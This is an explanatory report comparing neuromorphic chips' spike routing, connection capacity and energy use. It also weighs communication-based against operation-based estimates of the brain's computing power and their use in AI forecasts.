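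The higher speed also makes delays more important. A packet takes at least 0.44 microseconds to get from one SpiNNaker chip to the next, which is negligible in a simulation running in real time. On BrainScaleS-2, the same delay would equal 0.44 milliseconds in a brain. Heinemann and Schemmel's design reduces the delay to 16 nanoseconds, or 0.016 milliseconds of brain time.

The table compares single chips, including Intel's Loihi 2 and Zhejiang University's Darwin3, which both use a mesh. The Loihi 2 figures for synapses and links are averages for a large Intel machine. The Darwin3 power figure is an average over 64 chips, measured by Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *DarwinWafer*.

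| Chip | Neurons | Synapses | Routing | Links to other chips (billion bits per second) | Power (watts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpiNNaker | 16,000 | Depends on external memory | Multicast tree | 0.275 per link | 0.36 to 1 |
| SpiNNaker2 | 150,000 | Up to 10 million without external memory | Multicast tree | 6 per link | 0.24 to 2.2 |
| TrueNorth | 1 million | 256 million | Mesh | – | 0.06 |
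| Loihi 2 | 1 million | 110 million | Mesh | 35 in total | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | 512 | 131,072 | Grid of routing chips (simulated) | 22 per link (simulated) | – |
| Darwin3 | 2.35 million | 100 million | Mesh | – | 1.6 |

### What happens when there are too many spikes

An analog chip cannot pause its neurons while spikes wait in a queue. Heinemann and Schemmel's system therefore sends spikes without checking that they arrive, and they expect it to drop some when overloaded. They argue that a spiking network should tolerate small losses because real synapses are unreliable too. Data that must arrive intact, such as the chip's settings, travels over the same links, but the chips check it for errors and send it again if necessary.

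The comparison between dropped packets and failed synapses is only partly convincing. A failed synapse stops a spike from reaching one target, whereas a dropped packet can stop it from reaching any target beyond the link where the packet was lost. Losses also happen during bursts, when many neurons fire together and the spikes may matter most.

*A UDP Packet Format Establishing Adress Event Representation Communication* (2025) describes a format for sending spikes over ordinary computer networks. It also omits confirmation of delivery, because waiting for a reply would take too long, so the application has to tolerate some spikes being lost or arriving out of order.

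SpiNNaker2 has more safeguards against losing packets. If a packet's way out of a router is blocked, it waits in a buffer while others overtake it. The hardware can also store dropped packets and put them back into the network. At the receiving core, spikes wait in another buffer, and the user can choose whether a full buffer drops new spikes, overwrites old ones or blocks the network. If a core can't finish its work within a time step, it starts the next step late and may assign some spikes to the wrong step.

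Scholze and colleagues ran a working network close to this limit. Its 7,859 neurons recognise hand gestures from a camera that sends spikes. At 150 megahertz, many cores needed nearly 2 milliseconds to process each millisecond of input, so the team lengthened the time steps to 3 milliseconds. At 300 megahertz, the network ran in real time and recognised 92% of gestures. When the team sped up only the cores that had received many spikes, the network used 28% less energy and still met every deadline.

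A digital chip can instead take longer over each time step. Wang and colleagues measured this on 12 Loihi 2 chips with a model of a fruit fly's whole brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. To vary the traffic without changing the network, they made every neuron fire at random at a chosen average rate, and reduced the synaptic weights so that incoming spikes had almost no effect on firing. The table compares the time the chips took to simulate one second with the time taken by Brian 2, a simulator for ordinary computers.

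| Average firing rate | Loihi 2 (seconds) | Brian 2 (seconds) | Loihi 2's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 per second | 0.19 | 10.1 | 54 times |
| 5 per second | 0.95 | 10.7 | 11 times |
| 40 per second | 5.8 | 14.0 | 2.4 times |

Loihi 2's running time depends mostly on the number of spikes, while Brian 2 spends most of its time on work it must do even when few neurons fire. Hardware that works only when spikes arrive has a large advantage at the low firing rates that the brain's energy supply implies.

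### Connections fill the chips before neurons do

The 12 chips in the fruit fly simulation have a nominal capacity of more than 12 million neurons, but the model's 140,000 neurons filled them. Each chip held about 11,500 neurons, or 1% of its capacity, because it ran out of room for connections first.

Most neurons in a fly's brain have a modest number of connections, but one has 10,356 inputs and another has 9,783 outputs. Wang and colleagues' first method of storing the connections needed 20 chips and a limit of 4,096 inputs per neuron. A second method let inputs share entries in memory, which cut the largest number of stored inputs from 10,356 to 165. The whole network then fitted on 12 chips, although this method sends more spike messages. It also left 44% of the cores' memory unused on average, because the programs that direct outgoing spikes had reached their maximum size.

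*Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) finds the same kind of limit when simulating a worm's nervous system. The resources needed to fit the network onto the chip grew faster than the number of neurons. The paper attributes this to the connections between neurons.

SpiNNaker2 has a published speed of 1.8 billion synaptic events per second with over 150,000 neurons, but its memory limits how many synapses each neuron can have. In this test, each core has 128 kilobytes of memory and about 1,000 neurons, and the chip's software can't yet store synapses in external memory. At two bytes per synapse, a neuron can have at most 64 synapses, even if the memory holds nothing else. To reach 1.8 billion events per second, each synapse would have to receive over 180 spikes per second on average.

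### The same cortical circuit on different machines

Comparing chips is easier when they all run the same network. Since 2018, many groups have used Potjans and Diesmann's model of the cortex under one square millimetre of brain surface. It has 77,169 simple neurons and about 300 million synapses. Its neurons fire about three times per second on average, which produces roughly a billion synaptic events for each second of activity.

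Senk and colleagues collected the results up to 2023. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) added a result for the IPU, an AI chip made by Graphcore. The FPGAs in the table are chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A real-time factor below 1 means the simulation runs faster than a brain.

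| Machine | Year | Real-time factor | Energy per synaptic event (nanojoules) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 ordinary processors | 2018 | 2.5 | 9,900 |
| SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 2018 | 20 | 4,400 |
| SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 2019 | 1.0 | 600 |
| 4 ordinary processors | 2022 | 0.53 | 480 |
| One RTX 4090 graphics processor | 2023 | 0.27 | 74 |
| neuroAIx, 35 FPGAs | 2023 | 0.05 | 48 |
| 4 Graphcore IPUs | 2026 | 0.044 | 13 (chips only) |

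SpiNNaker became 20 times as fast in a year, with the same type of chip and twice as many boards. Most of the improvement came from software that divided the work of processing spikes among more cores. The 12 boards have 576 chips, so each chip simulated an average of only 134 neurons, less than 1% of its capacity. SpiNNaker's designers intended it to use steps of one millisecond, but this model needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds and has nearly 4,000 synapses per neuron.

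The cortical circuit was a much harder test of SpiNNaker than earlier ones. According to *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019), previous reports had put its energy use at 20 or 110 nanojoules per synaptic event. Its first run of the cortical circuit used dozens of times as much. Efficiency figures from other networks can therefore be very misleading for a network with realistic wiring.

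A single graphics processor now runs the circuit nearly four times as fast as SpiNNaker and uses an eighth of the energy. But SpiNNaker's chips are much older and were made with a 130-nanometre process, compared with 5 nanometres for the graphics processor. Senk and colleagues argue that speed should increase with the square of the reduction in feature size, and that a modern version of SpiNNaker would beat ordinary processors and graphics processors. They expect SpiNNaker2 to use about a tenth as much energy as its predecessor. That would be roughly 60 nanojoules per synaptic event, only slightly less than the graphics processor uses.

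Graphcore designed the IPU, the fastest machine in the table, for machine learning rather than for spikes. Each of its 1,472 cores has its own fast memory. To use this memory well, Schöfmann and colleagues arranged the cores in a grid. Each row gathers the spikes of one group of neurons, and each column holds the synapses of another group. A core therefore receives spikes from only one group of neurons and already has the matching synapses in its memory.

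Moving spikes is still the main difficulty, even with this arrangement. Delivering them to synapses takes the most time and updating the neurons the least. In each step, the average thread has 2.7 synaptic events to process, but the busiest has several times as many, and all the others wait for it. Using eight IPUs instead of four reduced the speed from 22.7 times real time to at most 15.6.

IBM's NorthPole, a chip for ordinary neural networks, takes the same approach without spikes, placing memory beside the circuits that do the arithmetic. Scholze and colleagues list it at 200 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 74 watts, or 2.7 trillion operations per joule. SpiNNaker2 reaches 2.8 trillion operations per joule on the same kind of arithmetic when all the data is already on the chip. This efficiency disappears once data has to come from external memory. For one large matrix multiplication,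 SpiNNaker2 used four times as much energy as an Nvidia A100 and took 700 times as long. But the comparison depends heavily on how regular the work is. In a language model whose units send signals only when they change enough, SpiNNaker2 used an eighteenth of the A100's energy, although it took eight times as long.

BrainScaleS is missing from the table because it has run only a reduced version of the cortical circuit. A complete BrainScaleS-1 machine, built on a single silicon wafer, has 43 million synapses, about a seventh of the number the full circuit needs. The reduced version ran 10,000 times as fast as a brain and used less than 12 nanojoules per synaptic event. Schöfmann and colleagues calculate that the full circuit would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips.

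Senk and colleagues describe a speed of 100 times real time as a goal for simulations used to study learning, which can take hours or days in a brain. At this speed, delays become a tighter limit than bandwidth, because each step of 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time has to finish in one microsecond. A message between two computers takes about half a microsecond on a modern supercomputer network and five microseconds on an older one. On graphics processors, starting a new program takes at least 2.5 microseconds, and one widely used simulator starts four in every step.

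### Announced capacity and published measurements

The largest neuromorphic machines have over a billion neurons, but most published figures about them describe their maximum capacity. Intel's Hala Point contains 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. Darwin Monkey, also called Wukong, contains 960 Darwin3 chips. Its developers at Zhejiang University announced it in August 2025 in *World's first 2-billion-neuron brain-inspired computer unveiled by ZJU*. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) gives the figure for its synapses. DarwinWafer, a smaller machine from the same university, has 64 Darwin3 chips on one wafer.

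| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron | Power (watts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hala Point | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 111 | 2,600 (maximum) |
| Darwin Monkey | Over 2 billion | Over 100 billion | About 50 | 2,000 |
| DarwinWafer | 0.15 billion | 6.4 billion | 43 | 100 |

Darwin Monkey has about 1/43 as many neurons as a human brain but at most about a thousandth as many synapses. Zhejiang University compares it to a macaque's brain by number of neurons, the more flattering measure. The university also reports, without giving any speeds, that the machine has simulated the brains of worms, zebrafish, mice and macaques "at different neuron scales" and has run a version of the language model DeepSeek.

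Zhu and colleagues built DarwinWafer because connections through circuit boards have far less bandwidth and use far more energy than connections within a chip. Using test programs that kept all 64 chips busy, they measured 4.9 picojoules per synaptic operation and a peak of 64 trillion operations per second. These two figures can't both apply at 100 watts, since 64 trillion operations per second at 4.9 picojoules each would take 314 watts. At 4.9 picojoules per operation, 100 watts would support about 20 trillion operations per second.

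Zhu and colleagues also put a model of a mouse brain on 32 of the chips. The model has 9.5 million neurons, slightly more than the mouse cortex another team simulated on the supercomputer Fugaku, but only 500 million synapses, about a fiftieth as many. They report a correlation of 0.645 between the model's connections and those of a real mouse, but don't report how long the simulation took.

Hala Point's designers, quoted in All About Industries, say it can run all its neurons 20 times faster than a human brain. They don't say which network this speed applies to, and they add that the machine isn't intended for modelling brains. Intel's peak figure is more than 380 trillion synaptic operations per second, or about 4 trillion for every 12 chips. The 12 chips that ran the fruit fly network at its highest firing rate processed about 100 million synaptic events per second, roughly 1/40,000 of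 that peak. The peak is probably for a network with regular connections that keep every circuit busy, unlike the fly's brain.

A SpiNNaker2 machine in Dresden may be the largest neuromorphic computer by number of neurons. It has 35,000 chips, enough for about 5 billion neurons at 150,000 per chip. If each chip reached 1.8 billion synaptic events per second, the whole machine would process 6 × 10^13 per second, more than three times AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain. In 2026, Scholze and colleagues were still developing the software to run networks across the whole machine.

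### What the cost of routing implies about the brain

Neuromorphic machines have plenty of speed but far too little room for connections. Hala Point already has more bandwidth than the brain's estimated traffic would require. Its links between chips carry 5 × 10^12 bytes per second, 5,000 times Christiano's estimate for long-distance communication across the whole brain. Its peak of 3.8 × 10^14 synaptic operations per second is well within AI Impacts' range for the brain. But it has less than a thousandth of the brain's synapses. At its peak, it would use each synapse about 3,000 times per second, while a synapse in the brain receives about one spike per second.

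The corpus callosum, the largest bundle of axons in the brain, has 260 million axons by Rosen and Halgren's count. If each carried one spike per second, a shared link would need a 28-bit address for every spike. The total would be 7.3 billion bits per second, a third of what one of Heinemann and Schemmel's simulated links can carry. A single link would need spare capacity for bursts, but a few dozen wires could carry this traffic.

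Because neurons on a neuromorphic chip share wires, each spike needs an address. Spikes in the brain don't need one, because an axon's physical route determines where they go. A chip with as many neurons as a human brain would need a 37-bit address for each spike, nearly four times the 10 bits of information that Christiano assumed a spike carries. It would also need memory for routing tables and lists of synapses, and time to search them. Much of the chip's routing work therefore comes from using a few fast wires to imitate many slow ones, so the share of a chip that goes to routing is a poor guide to the resources the brain needs for communication.

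Routing takes fairly little chip area and energy. SpiNNaker2's router takes up as much area as eight of the chip's 152 cores. Sending a packet over Qiao and Indiveri's link uses 11 picojoules, so a packet that crosses 20 such links on its way to 1,000 synapses uses about 220 femtojoules per synaptic event. Senk and colleagues cite 19 to 760 femtojoules for the brain, so the links alone would use about as much energy per event as the whole brain does. The IPUs use 13 nanojoules, or 13 million femtojoules, per event. Nearly all of that must go to finding and updating synapses, waiting for other cores and keeping the chips powered.

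Connections in a brain mainly use space and the energy needed to maintain axons, while connections on a chip use memory and time. Giving each neuron thousands of irregular connections is demanding in both, which supports the view that connectivity is a scarce resource in brains. But the chips can't show that the brain has more arithmetic capacity than it needs, because most of them, like the supercomputers, ran very simple neuron models, so moving spikes was bound to be the larger part of the work.

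## Communication-based and operation-based estimates compared

AI Impacts surveyed published estimates of the brain's computing power and found a range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s, though it said some of them did not look credible. Compared with that range, the communication-based estimates and Carlsmith's operation-based estimate are fairly close. Their closeness is not strong evidence that they are accurate, because they rely largely on the same inputs.

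### The estimates side by side

Carlsmith separately estimates the computation needed for a spike's effect on the neuron that receives it, including any learning at the synapse, and for the firing decision, the process that turns a neuron's inputs into spikes of its own. He puts each at between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s, and the total falls in the same range because he rounds to powers of ten. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

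The table compares these figures with the two communication-based ones. The last column gives the number of operations each estimate allows per synaptic event.

| Estimate | What it counts in the brain | Conversion | Result (FLOP/s) | Operations per synaptic event |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, simple synapses | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 0.1 to 1 spikes per second | 1 operation per event | 10^13 to 10^15 | 1 |
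| Carlsmith, complex synapses | The same | 100 operations per event | 10^15 to 10^17 | 100 |
| Carlsmith, firing decisions | 10^11 neurons | 100 to 1 million operations per neuron per second | 10^13 to 10^17 | – |
| Christiano, V100 comparison | 10^11 neurons, 1 spike per second, 10 bits per spike | The chip moves more data than the brain, so its speed is enough | 10^14 or less | 1 or less |
| AI Impacts, TEPS | 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, 0.1 to 2 spikes per second | 530 FLOP/s per TEPS | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | 530 |

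AI Impacts and Carlsmith start from almost the same number of synaptic events per second: 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 for AI Impacts, and 10^13 to 10^15 for Carlsmith. The gap between their results therefore comes from how many operations they count per event. Carlsmith's lower figure is one operation, an addition that changes the receiving neuron's voltage by the synapse's weight. His higher figure of 100 leaves room for modeling how the current at a synapse rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, which takes 40 operations by one published estimate, and for fairly elaborate learning rules. The TEPS conversion implies more than five times his higher figure and isn't based on a model of a synapse.

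Christiano's result is lower than the TEPS estimate mainly because he counts each spike once, at the neuron that sends it. If every neuron fires once per second, the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, so a V100 running at 10^14 FLOP/s can perform 0.1 to 1 operation per event. If each event takes one operation, his limit reaches Carlsmith's estimate only for the lower synapse count of 10^14.

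### How independent the two kinds of estimate are

The TEPS figure, which AI Impacts offered as a relatively independent check, shares its synapse count and firing rate with Carlsmith's synaptic budget. Carlsmith took AI Impacts' range for the firing rate, narrowed it slightly, and gave most weight to Lennie's energy calculations, which AI Impacts had also used. The two estimates' agreement about the number of synaptic events therefore adds no independent evidence.

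Dividing out that shared number leaves 530 operations per event to compare with Carlsmith's 1 to 100. The 530 comes from a separate source, but that source is only a handful of supercomputers, and newer machines give anything from 950 to 46,000 at 64-bit precision on dense problems. On sparse problems, the ratio falls to 75 for Fugaku and about 15 for a cluster of H100s, both within Carlsmith's range. This agreement may not be a coincidence, since a sparse problem and a simple synapse both need only an operation or two for each number fetched. But choosing the sparse ratio for this reason assumes that synapses are simple, so the agreement can't be used to check that assumption.

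Christiano's estimate has less in common with Carlsmith's. It doesn't use a synapse count, and it uses the information in each spike instead of the computation per synaptic event. Both estimates still depend on the number of neurons, which is known quite well, and on the less certain firing rate. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 1 spike per second increases Carlsmith's estimate of synaptic computation tenfold. The maximum information the same neurons could send, with spikes timed to the millisecond, increases nearly eightfold, because each spike carries slightly less information when spikes are more common.

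Such errors hardly affect the V100 comparison, because it gives the same answer, 10^14 FLOP/s or less, for any short-distance traffic up to the chip's 10^12 bytes per second. That limit is eight times the traffic Christiano's inputs imply. The comparison therefore provides little information about the brain.

Carlsmith's budget for firing decisions is arguably more independent of the TEPS figure, since it uses neither the firing rate nor the number of synapses. He multiplies the number of neurons by the operations per second needed to update each one. Treating each neuron as a simple threshold checked every 10 milliseconds gives 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons needs 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the opening and closing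 of ion channels, needs 120 operations every tenth of a millisecond, or about 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith considers this last figure more than enough. He also says that his low and high cases are neither principled nor fully independent, so the match between his two budgets shouldn't add much confidence.

Carlsmith attempts a better cross-check, one that avoids counting spikes and synapses, using the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an artificial neural network, recognises images about as well as people do on a standard test and uses 10^9 operations per image. People can recognise about ten images per second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s.

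Carlsmith then multiplies this figure by 10 to 1,000, to allow for what people do better than the network, and guesses what share of the visual cortex does such work. Scaling the result to the whole brain gives between 10^13 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This range covers most of the other estimates, but he admits he had no real basis for the factor of 1,000. He treats the result as weak evidence that his main range is not far too low.

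### Computation hidden inside neurons

The most serious objection to inferring the brain's computing power from its communication is that traffic between neurons doesn't show how much computation happens inside each one. A neuron that did an enormous amount of computation on its inputs would send the same kind of spikes as one that only added them up.

There is some evidence that neurons do computation that communication-based estimates miss. Carlsmith describes a 2020 study in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. They needed a seven-layer network, which Carlsmith estimates takes 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to run. For 10^11 neurons, that is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or millions of operations per synaptic event at one spike per second. When the team removed the currents through NMDA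 receptors from the simulation, a far smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. Both versions of the neuron have the same inputs and send their output as spikes, so a communication-based estimate would be the same for both.

Carlsmith gives the study limited weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network might well predict the neuron equally well, and they were predicting a simulated neuron's exact voltage and spike times, which may be far more detail than the brain needs. He also points out that the amount of computation needed to predict a system doesn't measure how much the system itself can compute. For example, a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer that may be needed to predict it.

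The shape of dendrites is another reason for doubt, an argument Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies one nonlinear step, such as a threshold, that takes 10 operations, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply their own nonlinear step before the cell body does the same with their results, the total is 1,120, only 11% more. Because dendrites form a tree, the number of nonlinear steps can't exceed the number of inputs, which limits the increase to about elevenfold.

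The cap assumes that the neuron handles every input at every time step, though, while Carlsmith's synaptic budget counts only the inputs that receive a spike. If the branches needed updating every millisecond while their inputs were mostly inactive, 100 or 1,000 of them per neuron could raise that budget a hundredfold or more. The branches may also be active themselves. In one set of recordings from living rats, dendrites produced their own spikes five to ten times as often as the cell body did.

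Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted thought that a neuron's limited input and output made complex processing unlikely. With 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, one spike per second at each, and 10 bits per spike, a neuron receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second and sends about 10. But a low data rate doesn't by itself limit how much computation a neuron performs on the data.

A task with little input and output can still require a lot of computation. RSA-240, a number set as a factoring challenge, is only about 800 bits long, but finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time at 2.1 billion cycles per second, or roughly 7 × 10^16 cycles for every bit of input. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano makes the same point using logic puzzles, where the answer may be a single bit. He is nonetheless very sceptical that one cortical neuron could learn even to recognise handwritten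 digits. Carlsmith suspects that the argument from limited input and output is a good one for neurons, which don't appear to be factoring numbers, but nobody he spoke to had made it precise.

The brain's energy supply sets a firmer limit on its hidden computation than its communication traffic does. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has no more than about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP available per second, and Christiano would bet that it uses at least ten of them for anything as useful as a floating-point operation. If Christiano is right, the brain performs at most 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and real neurons do at most a hundredth of the arithmetic in Beniaguev's networks. This limit is still 20,000 times Carlsmith's central estimate, and none of the extra computation would have to appear in the brain's traffic.

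### What an operation count leaves out

Operation counts, by contrast, leave out the limits of memory bandwidth and capacity. Ten V100s perform 10^15 FLOP/s, which matches Carlsmith's central estimate. But if each synaptic event takes one operation and requires reading a one-byte weight from memory, those ten chips can process only 10^13 events per second, the bottom of his range. Processing 10^15 events per second would take a thousand chips. The ten chips also have at most 1/300 of the memory needed to store the weights.

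Operation counts also don't measure whether results arrive on time. The Digital Brain simulation had enough throughput for its network at Lennie's firing rate but would probably still have run far slower than real time. Carlsmith assumes that every other resource is plentiful, which is a sensible way to isolate one quantity, but he notes that arithmetic is often not the bottleneck in brain modelling.

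### Communication in AI forecasts

Forecasters have mostly used operation-based estimates. Carlsmith wrote his study partly to supply figures for his colleague Ajeya Cotra, whose "biological anchors" framework uses estimates of the brain's computation to judge when training various AI systems will become feasible. He gives this as his main reason for focusing on FLOP/s. He also wanted to limit the study's scope and saw the growing supply of FLOP/s as a key cause of recent progress in AI, but none of these reasons is evidence that communication matters less.

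Cotra's choice is still practical, because a given model and a given amount of text largely fix the number of operations in a training run. The amount of data that the chips exchange depends on the batch size and on how engineers divide the work, so a forecaster can't infer it from the size of the model. The brain's traffic is an even less direct guide to training, because it describes a brain in use. Training a system can take far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions needs 10^10 operations to classify an image and took 10^19 to train.

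In a 2015 essay, the machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers estimated the brain's capacity from its operations but computers' capacity from their ability to move data. He treated each neuron as a small convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, with the branches of its dendrites as the filters. This gave 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, most of it in the cerebellum. He called the figure a lower bound because it left out glia and the chemical and genetic processes inside neurons.

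To measure computers, Dettmers used the sparse benchmark HPCG, on which Tianhe-2, the leading machine of the time, reached 0.58 petaflop/s. Matching his figure for the brain would take 21 doublings of that speed. He estimated that computers would match it in 2037 if speed grew in line with Moore's law as he applied it, in 2053 if speed doubled every 1.8 years, and in 2078 if it doubled every three years, as network bandwidth did. He thought it might take until after 2100, since deep learning depends on networks even more than HPCG does.

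Benchmark scores have since grown at a pace between Dettmers's two slower cases. LineShine's 22 petaflop/s in November 2026 is 38 times Tianhe-2's score, or one doubling every 2.2 years. At that rate, supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain in about 2060. If Carlsmith's central estimate is used instead, LineShine already exceeds the brain by a factor of 22 on the same benchmark. Correcting for data movement lowers LineShine's speed a hundredfold, whereas the two estimates of the brain differ by a factor of a million. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how much computation one believes neurons do internally.

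Dettmers's two choices are also hard to reconcile. If the brain does most of its work inside neurons, a computer could do most of that work on data it has already fetched, and its speed on dense problems would be the fairer measure. He also wrote that most neurons fire 50 to 1,000 times per second, which is far more than the brain's energy supply allows.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, also sets the spike count aside, but because he expects programmers to reproduce what groups of neurons do rather than the neurons themselves. A synapse both stores information and computes with it, so the brain may have to store the same fact at many synapses, and ten neighbouring synapses may act as a single connection. He therefore guesses that counting synapses overstates the brain's storage capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

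An engineer who works on AI chips objected that parallel processors also need copies of the same data. Assuming 68 trillion synapses, each updated 1,000 times per second, he calculated that 17 fast chips could do the arithmetic but that storing the weights would take about 960 A100s. Byrnes and the engineer disagreed about memory, and neither used the brain's communication traffic to resolve this.

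Newer forecasting work treats data movement mainly as a property of machines. Epoch AI estimated where communication would limit training runs, and Li (2026) measured the world's capacity to run AI agents. Both accounted for memory and links but did not compare them to a brain.

### Emulating a brain and matching its abilities

The brain's traffic sets a bandwidth requirement for one kind of machine, a simulation that reproduces the brain's wiring and follows its spikes. The delivery count sets the bandwidth its memory needs, and the source count sets the bandwidth needed between its parts. Both figures assume that the simulation runs at the brain's speed, and one that runs ten times slower needs a tenth of the bandwidth.

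Even for emulation, traffic between neurons sets only a lower bound on the computation needed. AI Impacts cites Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 estimates for three levels of detail: 10^18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons, 10^22 for the cells' electrical behaviour, and 10^25 if their chemistry is included. The same spikes pass between the neurons at all three levels. The lowest figure is a thousand times Carlsmith's central estimate. Updating synapses at every time step is enough to produce a gap of that size, since 10^15 synapses updated 1,000 times per second, at one operation per update, require 10^18 operations per second.

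A machine that only has to match the brain's abilities may need much less. Carlsmith illustrates this with a V100 chip. An investigator who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per cycle. With 2 × 10^10 transistors and 10^9 cycles per second, that would give 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s instead of 10^14. Counting traffic can lead to the same mistake. If every transistor sent one bit per cycle, the chip's internal traffic would be 2.5 × 10^18 bytes per second, millions of times its memory bandwidth. Communication-based estimates avoid this mistake only if spikes between neurons are the right level to count at, which nobody has established.

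Some evidence suggests that this level is too detailed. Carlsmith cites a finding that about ten variables describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. A program that worked directly with those variables would send far fewer messages.

Christiano doubts that efficient programs could save much computation across the full range of tasks people can do. A computer from the 1960s already sorted lists almost as efficiently as possible, and he expects that on at least one task that uses much of the brain's capacity, the brain's method is likewise within a factor of ten to a hundred of the best. This would limit how far a machine could reduce the number of operations below the brain's. The same argument would limit the machine's bandwidth only if one such task also required most of the brain's communication traffic, and Christiano gives no example of one.

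A system designed differently from a brain may need more bandwidth than a brain does. A language model with 100 billion one-byte weights, writing ten tokens per second for one user, reads 10^12 bytes per second from memory. That is eight times the traffic calculated from Christiano's inputs for all the spikes in a brain, even though the model does only some of what a brain does.
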